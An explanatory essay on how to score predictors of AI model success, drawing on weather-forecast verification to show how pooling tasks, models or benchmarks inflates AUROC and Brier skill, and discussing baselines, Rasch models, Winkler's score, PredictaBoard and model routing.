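
Weather forecasters ran into this problem because some places are much wetter or warmer than others. Hamill once calculated a ROC curve for wind forecasts five days ahead and found far more skill than experience suggested, and Juras had commented on surprisingly high skill in another team's rain forecasts. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, traced such results to pooling places with different climates.

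Their first simulation has two islands where forecasters know only the local climate. The daily maximum temperature is normally distributed on both islands with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is α on one and −α on the other. Each day's forecast is 100 random draws from the island's own distribution, and the share of draws above zero is the forecast probability that the temperature will exceed zero. The draws are unrelated to that day's weather, so a sensible skill score should be zero.

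Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island for each value of α and pooled the results. They calculated the Brier skill score, a ROC skill score equal to 2 × AUROC − 1, and the equitable threat score, which judges yes-or-no forecasts. If a, b and c are the shares of hits, false alarms and misses, and a_r is the share of hits expected by chance, the equitable threat score is

ETS = (a − a_r) / (a + b + c − a_r).

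All three scores rise as the islands' climates move apart. When α is about 1.28, the chances of exceeding zero are 0.9 and 0.1, the same as the success rates in the two-task example. The expected Brier skill score is then about 0.64, the ROC skill score 0.80 and the equitable threat score 0.47. For very large α, the scores approach 1 even if the forecasts contain no information about the day's weather, so it is hard to tell a good forecasting system from a mediocre one.

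The error arises because pooling uses a reference climate that neither island has, one in which the chance of exceeding zero is 0.5. When Hamill and Juras calculated the scores for each island separately and averaged them, the result was zero within sampling error.

In a talk with the same title, Hamill and Juras respond to the objection that pooled scores are correct and just use a different reference. They accept that scores can be calculated this way but argue against doing so, because the local climate is a hidden variable that leads people to wrong conclusions and makes real differences in skill harder to see. Their reply is convincing where everyone knows the local climate. The equivalent for a success predictor is the task's success rate, which a user knows only if the evaluated model has already attempted the task often enough.

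### Skill where the outcome is most uncertain

The second simulation concerns weighting. Both islands now have a mean temperature of 0, and the event is a temperature above 2. On island 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the forecasts are worthless. On island 2, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 with the observed temperatures, and the researchers increased the standard deviation of both forecasts and observations from 1 to 3. The table uses the event frequencies and threat scores that Hamill and Juras report for island 2 standard deviations of 1 and 3, along with the simple mean of the two islands' scores.

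| | Island 2 has a standard deviation of 1 | Island 2 has a standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Event frequency, island 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Event frequency, island 2 | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Threat score, island 1 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Threat score, island 2 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the two scores | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Pooled score | 0.19 | 0.50 |

When the event is equally rare on both islands, the pooled score is close to the mean of the two islands' scores. When the event becomes common on island 2, that island supplies more than 98% of the hits, and the pooled score nearly equals island 2's score. The forecasts for island 2 are skillful, but residents of island 1 could not tell from the pooled score that their own forecasts are useless. If the good forecasts had been on island 1 instead, pooling would have made the overall skill look too low. Hamill and Juras say that overestimates are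 more common in their experience.

They then tested the effect on real rain forecasts for the contiguous United States, covering every January and February from 1979 to 2003 on a grid with about 32 km spacing. The event was more than 5 mm of rain in 24 hours. Threat scores were highest in the south-east and along the west coast, where such days are common, and much lower in the north-western Great Plains. Pooling all places and days into a single table gave a score of about 0.415, higher than at most grid points. When they sorted the grid points into six groups by how often the event occurs, scored each group and averaged the results weighted by group size, the score fell to about 0.28. Using more than six groups made little difference.

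This drop of a third has two causes, which the comparison doesn't separate. The lower score no longer counts telling wet places from dry ones as skill. It also gives dry places, where the forecasts did worse, as much weight as wet ones. This second change reweights real skill, so the drop doesn't mean that a third of the skill was fictitious.

Hamill and Juras offer two remedies. Analysts with enough data can score each group of places separately and, if they need one number, average the scores, weighted by sample size. They can also redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature above the local median. The second remedy is hard to apply to success predictors because the benchmark usually fixes what counts as a success. If the grading is finer, such as 20 tests for a coding problem, an analyst could count a result above the evaluated model's median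 for that task as a success. But this changes what is being predicted, as Hamill and Juras warn, and a user who needs working code won't care whether an answer is above the median.

They also acknowledge that people pool because small groups give noisy scores, and outliers can distort an average of those scores. The verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, similarly recommends dividing a mixed sample into fairly uniform subsets, as long as each has enough cases to give trustworthy results.

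### Two ways to combine tasks

There are two natural ways to calculate one skill score from several task baselines, and they can disagree about whether a predictor has any skill. Let task k have n_k of the N items, let BS_k be the predictor's Brier score on it, and let B_k = p_k(1 − p_k) be the baseline's. The first formula adds up the errors before dividing:

ratio skill = 1 − Σ n_k BS_k / Σ n_k B_k.

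The second calculates a skill score for each task and then averages:

mean skill = Σ (n_k / N)(1 − BS_k / B_k).

Consider two tasks of equal size, with a predictor that does well on one and badly on the other.

| Task | Success rate | Baseline's Brier score | Predictor's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Y | 0.98 | 0.0196 | 0.0294 | −0.50 |

The ratio skill is 1 − 0.1794/0.2696, or 0.33, while the mean skill is −0.05. The skill would be 0.53 if measured against the overall success rate of 0.74.

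The ratio skill is a weighted average of the task skills, with weights proportional to n_k B_k. Task X has 93% of the weight and Task Y has 7%, because Task X's outcomes are much less certain. This is why Hamill and Juras find that the ratio formula solves the problem in their first simulation but not the one in their second. The ratio formula gives no credit for knowing the local climate, but it still gives the most weight to the places with the most uncertain weather. The mean formula solves both problems.

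Hamill and Juras illustrate the gap with a single dry day at two places. The forecast chance of rain is 5% at both, while the climatological chance is 5% at one and 25% at the other. The skill scores are 0 and 0.96, which average 0.48, but the ratio formula gives 0.92.

When tasks are weighted equally, a small error on a task that the model almost always gets right can produce a very negative skill and greatly lower the mean. Predicting 0.88 for every item instead of 0.98 would be enough to produce the predictor's −0.50 on Task Y. If the success rate were 0.998 and the predictor's squared error still exceeded the baseline's by the same 0.0098, its skill on the task would be −4.9. The mean skill would fall to −2.3 with no change on Task X, while the ratio skill would rise slightly, to 0.36.

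If Task Y had no failures in the test set and the baseline were its observed success rate, the baseline's error on that task would be zero and the mean skill would be undefined. Leaving out such tasks would exclude the ones on which the evaluated model is strongest. The ratio formula can keep them, because they add to the predictor's error but not to the baseline's.

The ratio formula is therefore the safer choice for a headline figure, particularly with a strong evaluated model. It measures the share of the total squared error that the predictor removes once the task rates are known, which is a reasonable aim if errors matter equally in every task. However, it should come with the results for each task, because the ratio skill can be 0.33 even when the predictions on Task Y are harmful. The plain difference between the two Brier scores, which Wheatcroft prefers to a skill score, works well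 for these per-task results. It is 0.10 for Task X and −0.01 for Task Y, which shows that the predictor fails on Task Y but adds little squared error there.

### Estimating the task rates

So far we have treated each task's success rate as known, but an analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of items, and the choice of items biases the skill score.

If the analyst uses the n test items themselves, the baseline is fitted to the outcomes it will predict. Its Brier score is p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the observed success rate. Since p̂ has a variance of p(1 − p)/n around the true rate p, the expected score is

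p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n).

The baseline therefore looks better than any real forecast of the task's success rate could, and the predictor's skill looks too low. If the rate comes from m separate items instead, the baseline is wrong by p̂ − p on average, which adds p(1 − p)/m to its expected squared error. The expected score becomes

p(1 − p)(1 + 1/m),

and the predictor's skill looks too high.

The table shows the effect on a predictor that gives every item the task's true success rate. Its skill should be 0 because it uses no information about individual items. The values come from dividing its expected Brier score by the baseline's expected score.

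| Items used for the rate | Skill, rate from the test items | Skill, rate from separate items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| 25 | −0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

These errors are large compared with many predictors' skill. With 25 items per task, a predictor with a true skill of 0.10 will appear to have a skill of about 0.06 if the success rates come from the test items. Some tasks have even fewer items. The 63 tasks that Zhou and colleagues collected for their study of demand ratings range from 14 to 493 items.

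Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the climate from a long series of independent observations, or from cross-validation if there isn't one. Leaving out each item's own outcome, as in the AUROC baseline, is equivalent to estimating the baseline from n − 1 separate items, so it overstates the baseline's error by a factor of n/(n − 1). Multiplying the in-sample score p̂(1 − p̂) by the same factor gives an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). All these corrections assume independent items, so repeated answers to one question shouldn't count as separate items.

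For a fair comparison with an external assessor, the baseline should take its task rates from the same training set of past successes and failures that the assessor learned from. The skill score then measures what the assessor learned from that set beyond each task's average success rate.

### Shrinkage for small tasks

When a task has few items, its observed success rate can be a worse baseline than the overall rate. Partial pooling, or shrinkage, helps as it did for within-task AUROCs. The baseline becomes a weighted average of the two rates, with a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²) on the task's observed rate and the rest on the overall rate. τ² is now the variance of the true task rates, and σ² is the error variance of the observed rate.

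Suppose true task rates vary around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst has ten earlier items from each task. The variance τ² is 0.01 and the mean uncertainty within tasks is 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, so σ² is about 0.015 and the weight is 0.4. A task with ten successes in ten attempts gets an estimate of 0.88 instead of 1.

| Baseline | Expected Brier score | Apparent skill of a predictor that knows only the true task rates |
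|---|---|---|
| True task rates | 0.150 | 0 |
| Shrunken task rates | 0.156 | 0.04 |
| Overall rate | 0.160 | 0.06 |
| Observed task rates | 0.165 | 0.09 |

The observed task rates are the weakest baseline here, and a predictor could beat them without knowing anything about individual items. Shrinking these rates gives the hardest baseline to beat that the earlier data allow. Shrinkage matters less with larger samples, because 100 earlier items per task would raise the weight on each task's observed rate to 0.87.

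### Skill scores can reward exaggeration

The Brier score is proper, meaning that a predictor gets its best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually estimates, but a skill score based on it is not generally proper. The skill score divides by the baseline's error, and if that error depends on the test outcomes, a predictor can improve its expected skill score by shifting its forecasts toward outcomes that make the baseline's error small.

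If a task has ten test items, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and the baseline is a constant 0.9 estimated earlier, a predictor that gives the true probability of 0.9 has a skill of 0. A predictor that gives 0.98 instead can have a higher expected skill. There is a 35% chance that all ten items succeed, in which case the baseline's total squared error is only 0.1 and the predictor's skill is about 0.96. If exactly one item fails, the baseline's error is 0.9 and the predictor's skill is about −0.07. The large gain when every item succeeds outweighs the more frequent small losses, so the expected skill is about 0.27, even though predicting 0.98 gives a worse expected Brier score than predicting 0.9 (0.096 against 0.09).

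With 100 items per task, the best exaggeration is about 0.91 and raises the expected skill by only about 0.001. The problem therefore mainly affects the mean formula when tasks are small, because each task has its own unstable denominator. The ratio formula sums the baseline's errors over all tasks, so its denominator varies much less. On any given test set, it also ranks predictors in the same order as their Brier scores, because all predictors share one denominator.

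Wheatcroft points out that fitting a model to an improper score leads to the wrong parameter values, even if the model has the right form and unlimited data. Developers should therefore train and select success predictors with the Brier score or log loss and calculate skill only for the report. If they need the mean formula for small tasks, they can estimate p(1 − p) for each task from separate items and use that as a fixed denominator. The skill score is then a weighted sum of Brier scores with weights that don't depend on the test outcomes, so exaggerating probabilities no longer improves the expected score.

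### Tasks the evaluated model has never attempted

A task's own success rate is a fair baseline only if someone could know it in advance. When a company considers using a model for a new kind of work, it has no success rate to look up, and predicting that rate is a large part of what it needs. In that case, the appropriate baseline is the model's average success rate on earlier tasks.

For example, suppose a model succeeded on half of all earlier items and has true success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two new tasks. A predictor gives 0.8 to every item of the first task and 0.2 to every item of the second. Its Brier score is 0.09 + 0.01, or 0.10, so its skill is 0.60 against the earlier average but −0.11 against the new tasks' own rates. Reporting both figures shows separately how well the predictor distinguishes between tasks and between items within a task. The positive figure is the relevant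 one for deciding where to use the model, because the predictor correctly identified the task that the model can do. The negative figure shows that the predictor can't help choose between items once the model has a track record on each task.

Zhou and colleagues tested their demand-based assessors on unfamiliar material using ADeLe, a set of 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. They first used ordinary cross-validation, in which the training data include other items from the same tasks. They then kept whole tasks out of training, and finally whole benchmarks. The study appeared in *Nature* in 2026, but the table gives the AUROCs from the 2025 preprint, averaged over the 15 evaluated models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

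| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Question text, through a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text, as averaged word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The three methods perform similarly on familiar tasks but very differently on new benchmarks. Demand ratings also lost the least calibration, with expected calibration error rising from 0.011 to 0.037, compared with 0.043 to 0.121 for the fine-tuned model. A plausible reason is that an assessor can learn to recognize familiar tasks from the wording of their questions, which doesn't help on a new benchmark, while a rating of how much logical reasoning an item requires means the same thing on any benchmark.

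The average combines different results for different kinds of evaluated model. For GPT-4o, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers attribute the general decline to gaps in the training data, which arise because benchmarks cover different combinations of demands, and to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models.

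The preprint gives one AUROC per evaluated model in each setting, not one per task, so these figures mix items from different tasks. On familiar tasks, if the researchers calculated AUROC over the whole battery, the published task sizes imply that about 98% of the pairs of one success and one failure come from two different tasks. The researchers' baseline, average accuracy, has an AUROC of 0.5, but the task-average predictor would be much stronger. If GPT-4o's success rates were spread evenly from 0.4 to 1 across tasks, which roughly fits its overall rate of 0.713, the task-average predictor would have an AUROC of about 0.74. The assessor's 0.882 would still be well above that, but the margin would be less than half its margin over the 0.5 baseline.

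A predictor deserves credit for identifying which new tasks and benchmarks are hard. The scores are therefore good evidence that demand ratings help anticipate success on unfamiliar work, but they don't show how much of the predictor's accuracy comes from distinguishing items within a new task. Calibration has a similar limitation, because overestimates on one task can cancel out underestimates on another within the same band of predictions.

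The preprint's description of its metrics doesn't specify whether the researchers combined the predictions from all the held-out groups before calculating AUROC. This could matter for the word-vector assessor, whose average of 0.480 on new benchmarks is below chance, because combining predictions can push a weak assessor's AUROC below 0.5. For example, an assessor that learns nothing from the questions might always predict the success rate of its training data. When an easy benchmark is held out, the remaining benchmarks have a lower average success rate, so the assessor gives the easy benchmark a lower probability than it gives a hard one. The combined predictions then rank the benchmarks in reverse order of success rate. With two benchmarks of equal size and success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined AUROC would be 0.10, while an AUROC calculated separately for each benchmark would be 0.5.

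### Checking the scoring code

Hamill and Juras recommend scoring the climate forecast itself to confirm that it shows no skill, which catches many of these errors. For a success predictor, this means running the task-average predictor's probabilities through the same code as the real predictions. For the two tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, this should give the following results.

| Calculation | Score of the task-average predictor |
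|---|---|
| Brier skill against the overall rate | 0.64 |
| 2 × pooled AUROC − 1 | 0.80 |
| 2 × within-task AUROC − 1 | 0 |
| Brier skill against the task rates, by either formula | 0 |

The first two calculations fail the check, so neither can support a claim about knowledge of individual items. The ratio and mean formulas both pass by giving zero, so the check doesn't determine how to weight the tasks. When the evaluated model has never attempted the tasks, the no-skill prediction is the success rate in the training data. Running the check with that prediction would show the reversed ranking in the two-benchmark example.

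The check also detects mismatched baselines. Suppose the no-skill predictions use success rates from ten earlier items per task, but the code calculates its baseline from the ten test items. The expected error is 1.1p(1 − p) for the predictions and 0.9p(1 − p) for the baseline, so the skill is about −0.22. When both use the same rates, the skill is exactly zero.

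## Scores pooled over several evaluated models

When a test set combines results from several evaluated models, a success predictor can score well by distinguishing strong models from weak ones, just as it can by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. In this invented example, a strong model and a weak model attempt equal numbers of easy and hard items.

| Success rate | Easy items | Hard items | All items |
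|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| Weak model | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.425 |
| Both models | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.60 |

Suppose a predictor uses only the averages in the four inner cells. It gives every item in a cell that cell's average, such as 0.60 for each hard item that the strong model attempts, so it can't distinguish between items in the same cell. Its Brier score is 0.156, and its skill depends on the baseline.

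| Baseline | Baseline's Brier score | Baseline's pooled AUROC | Skill of the cell-average predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Each model's success rate | 0.209 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Each task's success rate | 0.189 | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Each cell's success rate | 0.156 | 0.83 | 0 |

The predictor's pooled AUROC of 0.83 and skill of 0.35 come entirely from four averages. Using each model's own success rate as the baseline removes less than a third of the apparent skill, because the score still includes the gain from separating hard items from easy ones.

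### Model ability plus item difficulty

Cell averages need enough items for every combination of model and task. A baseline that combines one number per model with one number per task needs much less data, but adding the model and task effects as probabilities works badly. The strong model is 0.175 above the overall average of 0.60, and easy items are 0.225 above it, so the baseline predicts a success rate of 1.00 for the strong model on easy items, which would mean that it never fails.

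The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, adds the effects on a different scale. It gives each evaluated model an ability θ and each item a difficulty z, and predicts

P(v = 1) = σ(θ − z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

θ − z is the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, moving from easy to hard items lowers the log-odds by 2.54 for the strong model and 2.58 for the weak one. A single difference in difficulty therefore fits both models closely, even though the success rate falls by 0.35 for the strong model and 0.55 for the weak one. The best-fitting Rasch model, with one difficulty per task, predicts success rates on easy and hard items of 0.951 and 0.599 for the strong model and 0.699 and 0.151 for the weak one. The cell-average predictor has almost no skill relative to this baseline.

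Giving each item its own difficulty makes the baseline harder to beat. The baseline still ranks the items in the same order for every evaluated model, because a model's ability shifts all its log-odds of success equally. A predictor then has to explain how a particular model departs from that order.

For example, suppose one model gets 90% of maths items and 60% of law items right, while another gets 60% and 90%. Both models and both subjects average 75%, so the Rasch model with one difficulty per subject predicts 75% everywhere. A predictor that uses each model's accuracy in each subject has a skill of 0.12 against this baseline, entirely because it accounts for which subject each model is better at.

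In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted Rasch models to the answers of 183 language models to 78,712 questions from 22 datasets. They hid 20% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. The average AUROC on the hidden answers was 0.83 with one ability per language model and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset, which suggests that language models differ somewhat in which datasets they are good at. An assessor tested on the same answers would need to beat these figures to show that it uses information beyond general ability and difficulty.

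The researchers also tested predictions based only on each language model's average or only on each question's average. They conclude that much of the predictive power comes from question difficulty, and attribute this to the dataset having far more questions than language models. The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, because a million equally hard questions would all have the same average success rate, and those averages wouldn't help predict which answers are correct. The contribution of difficulty depends on how much success rates vary between questions compared with between language models.

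Truong and colleagues also estimated a language model's average score or its Rasch ability from 50 questions and used it to predict the answers to another 50. The average score had an AUROC of 0.50 and the Rasch model 0.78. Within a single language model, the average score always has an AUROC of 0.50, however accurate it is, because it gives every question the same prediction. Truong and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that average scores generalise poorly, but their test with deliberately easy and hard sets of questions is better evidence. In that test, the average score was often far from its value on the full dataset, while the Rasch estimates covered their full-dataset values.

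### Items that no other model has attempted

The Rasch model can estimate a question's difficulty only from language models' graded answers to it, so the difficulty of a new question must be predicted from the question itself. Truong and colleagues trained a linear model to do this from a numerical representation of the question's text. The predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as difficulties estimated from graded answers. They also predicted the abilities of new language models from the amount of computation used to train them. The AUROC was 0.82 on language models and questions outside the training data.

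Ge and colleagues found a larger loss in predictive performance when the difficulty of coding problems was unknown. The evaluated models were agents, each combining a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. They predicted each agent's ability as the sum of a language-model part and a scaffold part, so they could estimate the ability of a new combination if its language model and scaffold had each appeared in other agents.

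| Test data | Information used | AUROC, SWE-bench Verified | AUROC, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| New problems | Agent's ability and predicted difficulty | 0.841 | 0.792 |
| New agents | Problem's success rate among other agents | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| New agents | Predicted ability and known difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |

The baseline gives every problem the same score for any one agent, so the first row can exceed 0.5 only because the AUROC pools several agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictor for new problems is 0.341 above chance but only 0.123 above this baseline. The two settings use different test data, so comparisons between them are rough, but known difficulties seem to raise the AUROC considerably more than predicted ones.

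On entirely new benchmarks, a baseline using the language model's average success rate had AUROCs of 0.571 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.637 on GSO, a set of software optimisation problems. The best predictors had AUROCs of 0.696 and 0.743. A Rasch-type model had about 0.91 on both, but it was fitted to all the data, including the test outcomes, so its score is a ceiling for the additive approach rather than a baseline available in advance.

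### Winkler's score

Researchers can also score each evaluated model separately and adjust for its success rate. The Brier skill score does this, but it falls towards zero when the model almost always succeeds. In 1994, Robert Winkler published an alternative adjustment, which Pacchiardi and colleagues apply to the Brier score in PredictaBoard, a benchmark for success predictors.

Let c be the evaluated model's success rate. For each item, start with the squared error of always predicting c and subtract the squared error of the prediction a. This gives the predictor's gain:

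(1 − c)² − (1 − a)² for a success, and c² − a² for a failure.

The gain is zero if the prediction is c. Winkler's score divides the gain by (1 − c)² if the prediction is above c, and by c² otherwise, so that a perfect prediction scores 1. It then averages these ratios over all items.

If a group of items has a calibrated prediction p, the constant c has an average squared error of p(1 − p) + (p − c)², while the predictor's is p(1 − p). The average gain is therefore (p − c)². For the running example, this gives:

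| Predictor | Prediction | Share of items | Average gain | Divisor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.563 |
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.250 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.360 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.0081 | 0.9025 | 0.009 |

Weighting each group by its share of items gives a Winkler score of 0.41 for A's predictor and 0.27 for B's. Their Brier skill scores are 0.375 and 0.06. For Model B, the Brier skill score divides every gain by 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Winkler's score divides by a nineteenth of that for predictions above 0.95 and by 19 times that for predictions below it. As a result, B's 0.98 group supplies 99% of its Winkler score but only a quarter of its Brier skill.

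Winkler's score changes much less with the success rate. In the next table, A's predictor stays calibrated and keeps giving its high score to 75% of successes and 12.5% of failures, so its AUROC is 0.81 in every row.

| Success rate | Brier skill | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

At Model B's success rate of 0.95, Model A's predictor would score 0.49, compared with 0.27 for Model B's. On this measure, the gap between the predictors is larger at equal success rates than it was originally.

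The unequal divisors also affect which predictor looks better for a single evaluated model. Suppose two more predictors, E and F, estimate Model B's probability of success on each of the 200 items, ten of which it fails. E assigns 100 items a probability of 1, and all of them succeed. It assigns the rest 0.90. F assigns two items a probability of 0, and both fail. It assigns the rest about 0.96. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated.

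| Predictor | Brier skill | Winkler's score |
|---|---|---|
| E, finds certain successes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| F, finds certain failures | 0.19 | 0.05 |

E is more useful for releasing half the answers unchecked, while F is better for someone who can check only two answers and wants both to be wrong. When the evaluated model is strong, Winkler's score mostly rewards finding safe items, so it is a poor choice for finding rare failures. When the model rarely succeeds, the score mostly rewards finding likely failures instead.

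The small divisor also magnifies errors. Predicting 0.98 for every item when the true rate is 0.95 lowers Brier skill by 0.02 but Winkler's score by 0.36. Chance also affects the score. If two of the failures in B's 0.86 group swapped places with two successes in its 0.98 group, its Winkler score would fall from 0.27 to 0.03. The same kind of swap among Model A's 100 items would lower its predictor's score from 0.41 to 0.30.

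Winkler's score avoids one weakness of averaged skill scores, which is that exaggerating a prediction can raise its expected score. If c is fixed in advance, the divisor in Winkler's score depends on the prediction but not on the outcome. A prediction on the opposite side of c from the true probability then can't have a positive expected gain, and on the same side, the true probability gives the highest expected score.

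### PredictaBoard and the accuracy of the evaluated model

Pacchiardi and colleagues collected results from 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that mixes subjects such as law and engineering. For each model, they trained 12 external assessors, one for each combination of four ways of representing a question's text and three classifiers, giving 492 model-assessor pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part. For the 38 models that also had results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult and varied tasks, they tested the assessors on that benchmark too.

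Most assessors did little better or worse than chance on AUROC, or than predicting the model's average success rate on Winkler's score. The best had an AUROC near 0.7 or a Winkler score near 0.15. No text representation was consistently best. XGBoost had lower Winkler scores than the other classifiers, which the researchers attribute to poor calibration. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, especially for calibration.

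High AUROCs occurred only for accurate models, although not every accurate model had one. Within the cluster of models with high accuracy and high AUROC, the two were negatively correlated. Winkler's score showed a similar but less clear pattern. For the least accurate models, no assessor had a Winkler's score above zero, and assessors with richer representations of the text did worse than those that used word counts. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the richer assessors overfitted and that these models are inherently hard to predict.

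Guessing probably explains part of this. Suppose a weak model knows the answers to 10% of ten-option questions and guesses the rest. It gets 19% right, nearly half of those by luck. Even a predictor that perfectly identified which answers the model knows would have an AUROC of only 0.76. For a model that knows 70% of the answers, the same ideal predictor would have an AUROC of 0.98. The weak model's assessor could therefore have a lower AUROC than the stronger model's, even if both were equally good at detecting what their models know.

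This matters for the researchers' claim that AUROC can be "seamlessly used to compare" assessors for models of different accuracy. They argue that random scores always give 0.5 and perfect scores always give 1, whatever the success rate. That is true, but the score distributions that AUROC depends on usually differ between models, and so does the highest AUROC any predictor could reach. A difference in AUROC shows that an assessor separates one model's outcomes better than another's, but not whether the assessor or the model is responsible.

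Comparing each assessor with its own model's average also does not correct for differences between subjects. Suppose half of the questions are on one subject, where a model's success rate is 0.85, and half are on another, where it is 0.55. An assessor that predicts the subject's success rate for every question would have an AUROC of 0.68 and a Winkler score of 0.15. These scores are close to the best results in PredictaBoard, although the assessor cannot distinguish questions within a subject. If the model's success rate were still 0.70 overall but the same in both subjects, the same kind of assessor would have an AUROC of 0.50 and a Winkler score of 0.

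The best assessors may well do more than recognise subjects, but the published summary scores aren't enough to show whether they do. The researchers released the results for individual questions, so anyone could test this by comparing the assessors with a baseline of subject averages.

Pacchiardi and colleagues combine accuracy with predictability in their main ranking by measuring the share of questions a user could accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit. This prevents a model that always fails, and is therefore perfectly predictable, from coming first. At each limit, the best model-assessor pairs all included models from the top quarter for accuracy. The ranking suits someone choosing a complete system, but it doesn't measure the assessor alone, because the model's accuracy contributes to it directly.

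### One assessor for many models

Training a separate assessor for each new model requires thousands of graded answers from that model. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to reduce this number by sharing one assessor across models. They tested each new model on about 100 reference items, then gave the assessor those results and the features of the item to be predicted. They had trained the assessor on data from earlier models to relate such results to success on other items.

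They compared several methods that used different amounts of information:

| Method | Results from earlier models | Results from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared assessor | All training items | About 100 selected items |
| Random selector | All training items | About 100 random items |
| All train data | All training items | None |
| Reference only | None | About 100 selected items |
| Specific assessor | None | All training items |

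The study used two collections of datasets, one with 4,285 items and 30 models from different companies, and the other with 37,529 reasoning items and 14 OpenAI models. The new models included GPT-4 versions on the reasoning items and versions of Claude and Llama on the other collection. On new items from familiar datasets, the specific assessor always had the highest AUROC. The shared assessor was usually close, and it nearly always matched or beat "all train data" and "reference only". Random reference items worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

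The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each new model, so knowing which models are strong couldn't raise the scores. The "All train data" baseline is particularly useful because it predicts the same probability for an item whichever new model attempts it, so it represents the item's general difficulty. If models differed only in overall ability, the 100 reference results could not improve on this baseline's ranking of items. Any real improvement must come from something more specific about the new model, although this could be as simple as being good at arithmetic and bad at spatial reasoning.

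The advantage did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar datasets. In four of the seven such tests, "all train data", "reference only" or both beat the shared assessor. The specific assessors also sometimes did poorly, despite having far more results from the new model.

The evaluated models are now old, with GPT-4 versions from 2023 and early 2024 among the newest, so the AUROCs are weak evidence about current systems. How much data a new model requires is still an open question. PredictaBoard returned to separate assessors but provided a fixed dataset for comparing them. Truong and colleagues summarised each language model by a single ability, and Ge and colleagues split that ability into two parts so that they could predict it before testing a new agent. Zhou and colleagues described items by their demands but still trained a separate assessor for each model.

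### Choosing between models

A router chooses which model will answer each query. A success predictor can have a high AUROC for every candidate model and still be useless for this. Suppose Models G and H attempt the same 1,000 items:

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Both succeed | 600 |
| Both fail | 200 |
| Only G succeeds | 120 |
| Only H succeeds | 80 |

A predictor gives models G and H a score of 1 on items where both succeed, 0 where both fail and 0.5 where only one succeeds. Its AUROC is about 0.98 for each model separately and for the pooled data, but it can't choose between the models because it gives them equal scores on every item.

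The router's choice affects its accuracy only on the 200 items where the outcomes differ. If it chooses the successful model on a share s of these items, its accuracy is 0.60 + 0.20s. Choosing at random gives 0.70, while always choosing G gives 0.72, because G is the successful model on 60% of the 200 items. To improve on the best single model, s must therefore be above 0.60, not just above 0.50.

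The share s is equivalent to within-task AUROC if each item is a task and the two models' answers are the attempts. Calculating it requires results from both models on the same items. *LLMRouter* (2026) describes some routers that learn from each candidate's correctness and others that learn from pairwise comparisons. Both kinds can be tested this way.

A predictor based only on ability and difficulty always gives the stronger model a higher chance of success, so a router that uses it and ignores cost sends every query to that model. Difficulty becomes useful when the stronger model costs more. In the first example of this section, the strong model raises the success rate by 0.25 on easy items and 0.45 on hard ones. If its extra cost is equivalent to 0.35 successes per item, using it only for hard items gives an average value of 0.475, compared with 0.425 for using either model alone. Knowing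 which items are generally hard can therefore save money, even without information about each model's particular strengths.

Existing routers seem to rely heavily on such broad patterns. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that their accuracies converge far below a perfect router's. It attributes this to routers learning how capable each model is in general instead of how the models differ on individual queries. *LLMRank* (2025) also reports that many methods send most queries to the single best model at a given cost.

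*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* helps explain why simple methods do well on familiar tasks. One common router finds the training queries most similar in meaning to a new query and chooses the model that did best on them. On two routing datasets, more than 95% of the 100 nearest training queries came from the same benchmark as the new query. The router was therefore mostly using each model's average score on that benchmark or subject, and it did only slightly better than looking up those averages directly.

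This advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the new query's benchmark from the training data. The table shows average utility, which is success minus a penalty for cost.

| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| Nearest queries by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
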